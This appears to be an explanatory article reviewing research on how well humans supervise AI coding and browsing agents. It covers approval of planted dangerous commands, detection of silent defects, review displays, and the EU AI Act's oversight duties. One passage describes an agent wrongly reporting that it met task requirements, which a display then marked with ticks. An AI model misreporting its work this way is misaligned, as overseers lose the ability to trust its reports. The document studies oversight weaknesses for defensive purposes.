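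Interruptions can also rise without closer monitoring. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who have turned off permission requests can no longer stop the agent by rejecting one, so interruptions may partly replace rejections. Many interruptions were also not responses to mistakes. Anthropic used its own AI model to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help to continue alone.

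The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later. A user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by then. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing than others to delegate in their first week. Following the same users over time would show how much each of them changed.

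Even then, the number of interruptions would not show how well people were watching unless researchers also knew which turns had needed one.

### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The company suggests that many users approve requests by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work going, rather than growing trust. But a high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve by reflex, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve those too.

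Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is much better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve requests from the start.

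The testers were also working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Anthropic had a reason to publicise the result, since it was replacing permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, testers rejected only 13.6% of the commands, so an approval in this study was almost no evidence that someone had recognised the danger. The study recorded only each tester's decision, so the result does not show whether testers didn't read the command or read it without understanding it.

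People did better in a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Thirty-four people from outside the software industry each approved or rejected 18 actions by an assistant managing their email and travel. The requests described each action in plain language. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds per decision.

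Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had requested the call, while only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of those who approved the call may have noticed that it was extra and welcomed it. Yan did not test what participants had understood, so it is unclear from the approvals whether they had missed a problem or wanted the assistant to act.

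Another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow it, never allow it, or ask. They then received about 11 requests instead of 18. Despite having fewer requests to read, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. The comparison is imperfect because they saw requests only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, and because some joined after Yan stopped assigning people at random.

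### Planted defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of observation with understanding. Thirty-six people each supervised a coding agent through six short Python tasks. They wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers logged their clicks, typing, tests and messages to the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the tests but was wrong. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

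In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers had planted the defects, so they knew which checks could expose each one and had a standard for which checks were required. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 tasks with a silent defect and a recorded result.

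| How far the checking went | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Recognised the defect through a specific check and fixed it | 26 |
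| Fixed the defect without such a check | 2 |

Participants made some extra check in 65 of the 71 tasks but fixed only 28 defects, so whether they had checked was a poor guide to whether they had found the problem. What they had checked was a much better guide, since they fixed 26 of the 35 defects for which they had produced revealing evidence (74%) but only 2 of the other 36 (6%). In five tasks they had the evidence but missed what it meant, much like the AutoCAMS students who followed wrong advice after complete checks.

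Participants also improved in a way that the number of checks would not have shown. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, while the share of tasks with an extra check stayed at about 92%. Participants were making better checks and understanding the results better.

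Gaze was a poor guide to whether someone would fix a defect. Across all participants, people made fewer fixations per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect (147) than in tasks where they missed it (167). But as in the example of Ana and Ben, the relation reversed when each person was compared with themselves. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute in the task where they fixed it. After adjustment for time on task and other factors, the relation between fixation rate and success was too uncertain to be useful. However, these were general measures of eye movement and did not record whether someone had looked at the faulty lines.

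Time on task was a better sign of whether participants caught the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference exaggerates how much longer they spent checking. They also went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% on tasks where they did not. These pauses could include reading or thinking about the code, which a keystroke log doesn't distinguish from inactivity.

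Participants often did not know they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them. This doesn't support the idea that experienced users interrupt more because they have learned to spot trouble. However, the study involved 36 people doing short exercises, so it is weak evidence about users with hundreds of sessions.

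A visible failure may make supervisors more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed tests. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the difference may not hold in a larger study. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, one early failure still protected people after 20 correct diagnoses.

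### Review time, display design and knowledge of the code

Reviewers who spend longer do not always catch more errors. In the last of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered eight questions correctly. They had the agent's ordinary log with screenshots for half of the questions, and for the rest a new display that also listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with ticks for those it had met.

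Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary log and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Going by the averages, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but their average confidence when doing so was 3.6 out of 7 with the log and 4.8 with the new display. The researchers suggest that the new display's ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement received a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it.

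With the ordinary log, participants spent 252 seconds on wrong answers they accepted and 271 seconds on those they rejected. With the new display, the times were 234 and 230 seconds. Unlike in the coding experiment, review time was therefore little help in telling missed errors from detected ones. A suggested limit of five minutes per question probably made the times more alike.

Researchers can also test supervisors by asking them about the work afterwards. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited the code and let them accept or reject each change. The other had a chatbot that supplied only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly without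 access to it.

Students who used the agent finished faster and produced more accurate websites, but they knew much less about their code, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. This is the out-of-the-loop problem in a new setting. Agent users who accepted changes automatically tended to score lower, so in this study a review action did predict knowledge. But students who cared less about the task may have both accepted changes automatically and learned less. Some questions tested whether students remembered which elements were in their code, which a programmer can normally look up.

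Working code does not prove that the developer understands it. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded how ten experienced developers divided their time between activities such as watching the agent, reviewing its changes and running tests. They then graded each developer's explanation of the finished code. Test results and explanations matched for eight developers, but one passed most tests without being able to explain the solution, and another explained it well but passed few. The groups who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves. Because the study had only ten participants, this pattern is tentative and worth testing again.

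*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but some of it was falsely labelled as AI-written. The label made reviewers look for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, did not change. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them, so the extra looking could have been careful checking or just suspicion.

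### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. This requirement depends on what an agent is used for, so it usually would not apply to an ordinary coding assistant.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. How much oversight is needed depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

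These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not define how to show that an overseer is aware of what the system is doing. It sets no required detection rate, test or minimum review time, and the Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards and European Commission guidelines.

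Many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so a log of approvals would be poor evidence of compliance. Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its experiment supports the argument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several safeguards, including measuring oversight quality from people's behaviour. For a high-risk system, a provider could plant realistic faults during testing and report how many the overseers noticed, understood and corrected. A minimum reading time would be easier to enforce, but overseers could learn to wait it out, as drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel.
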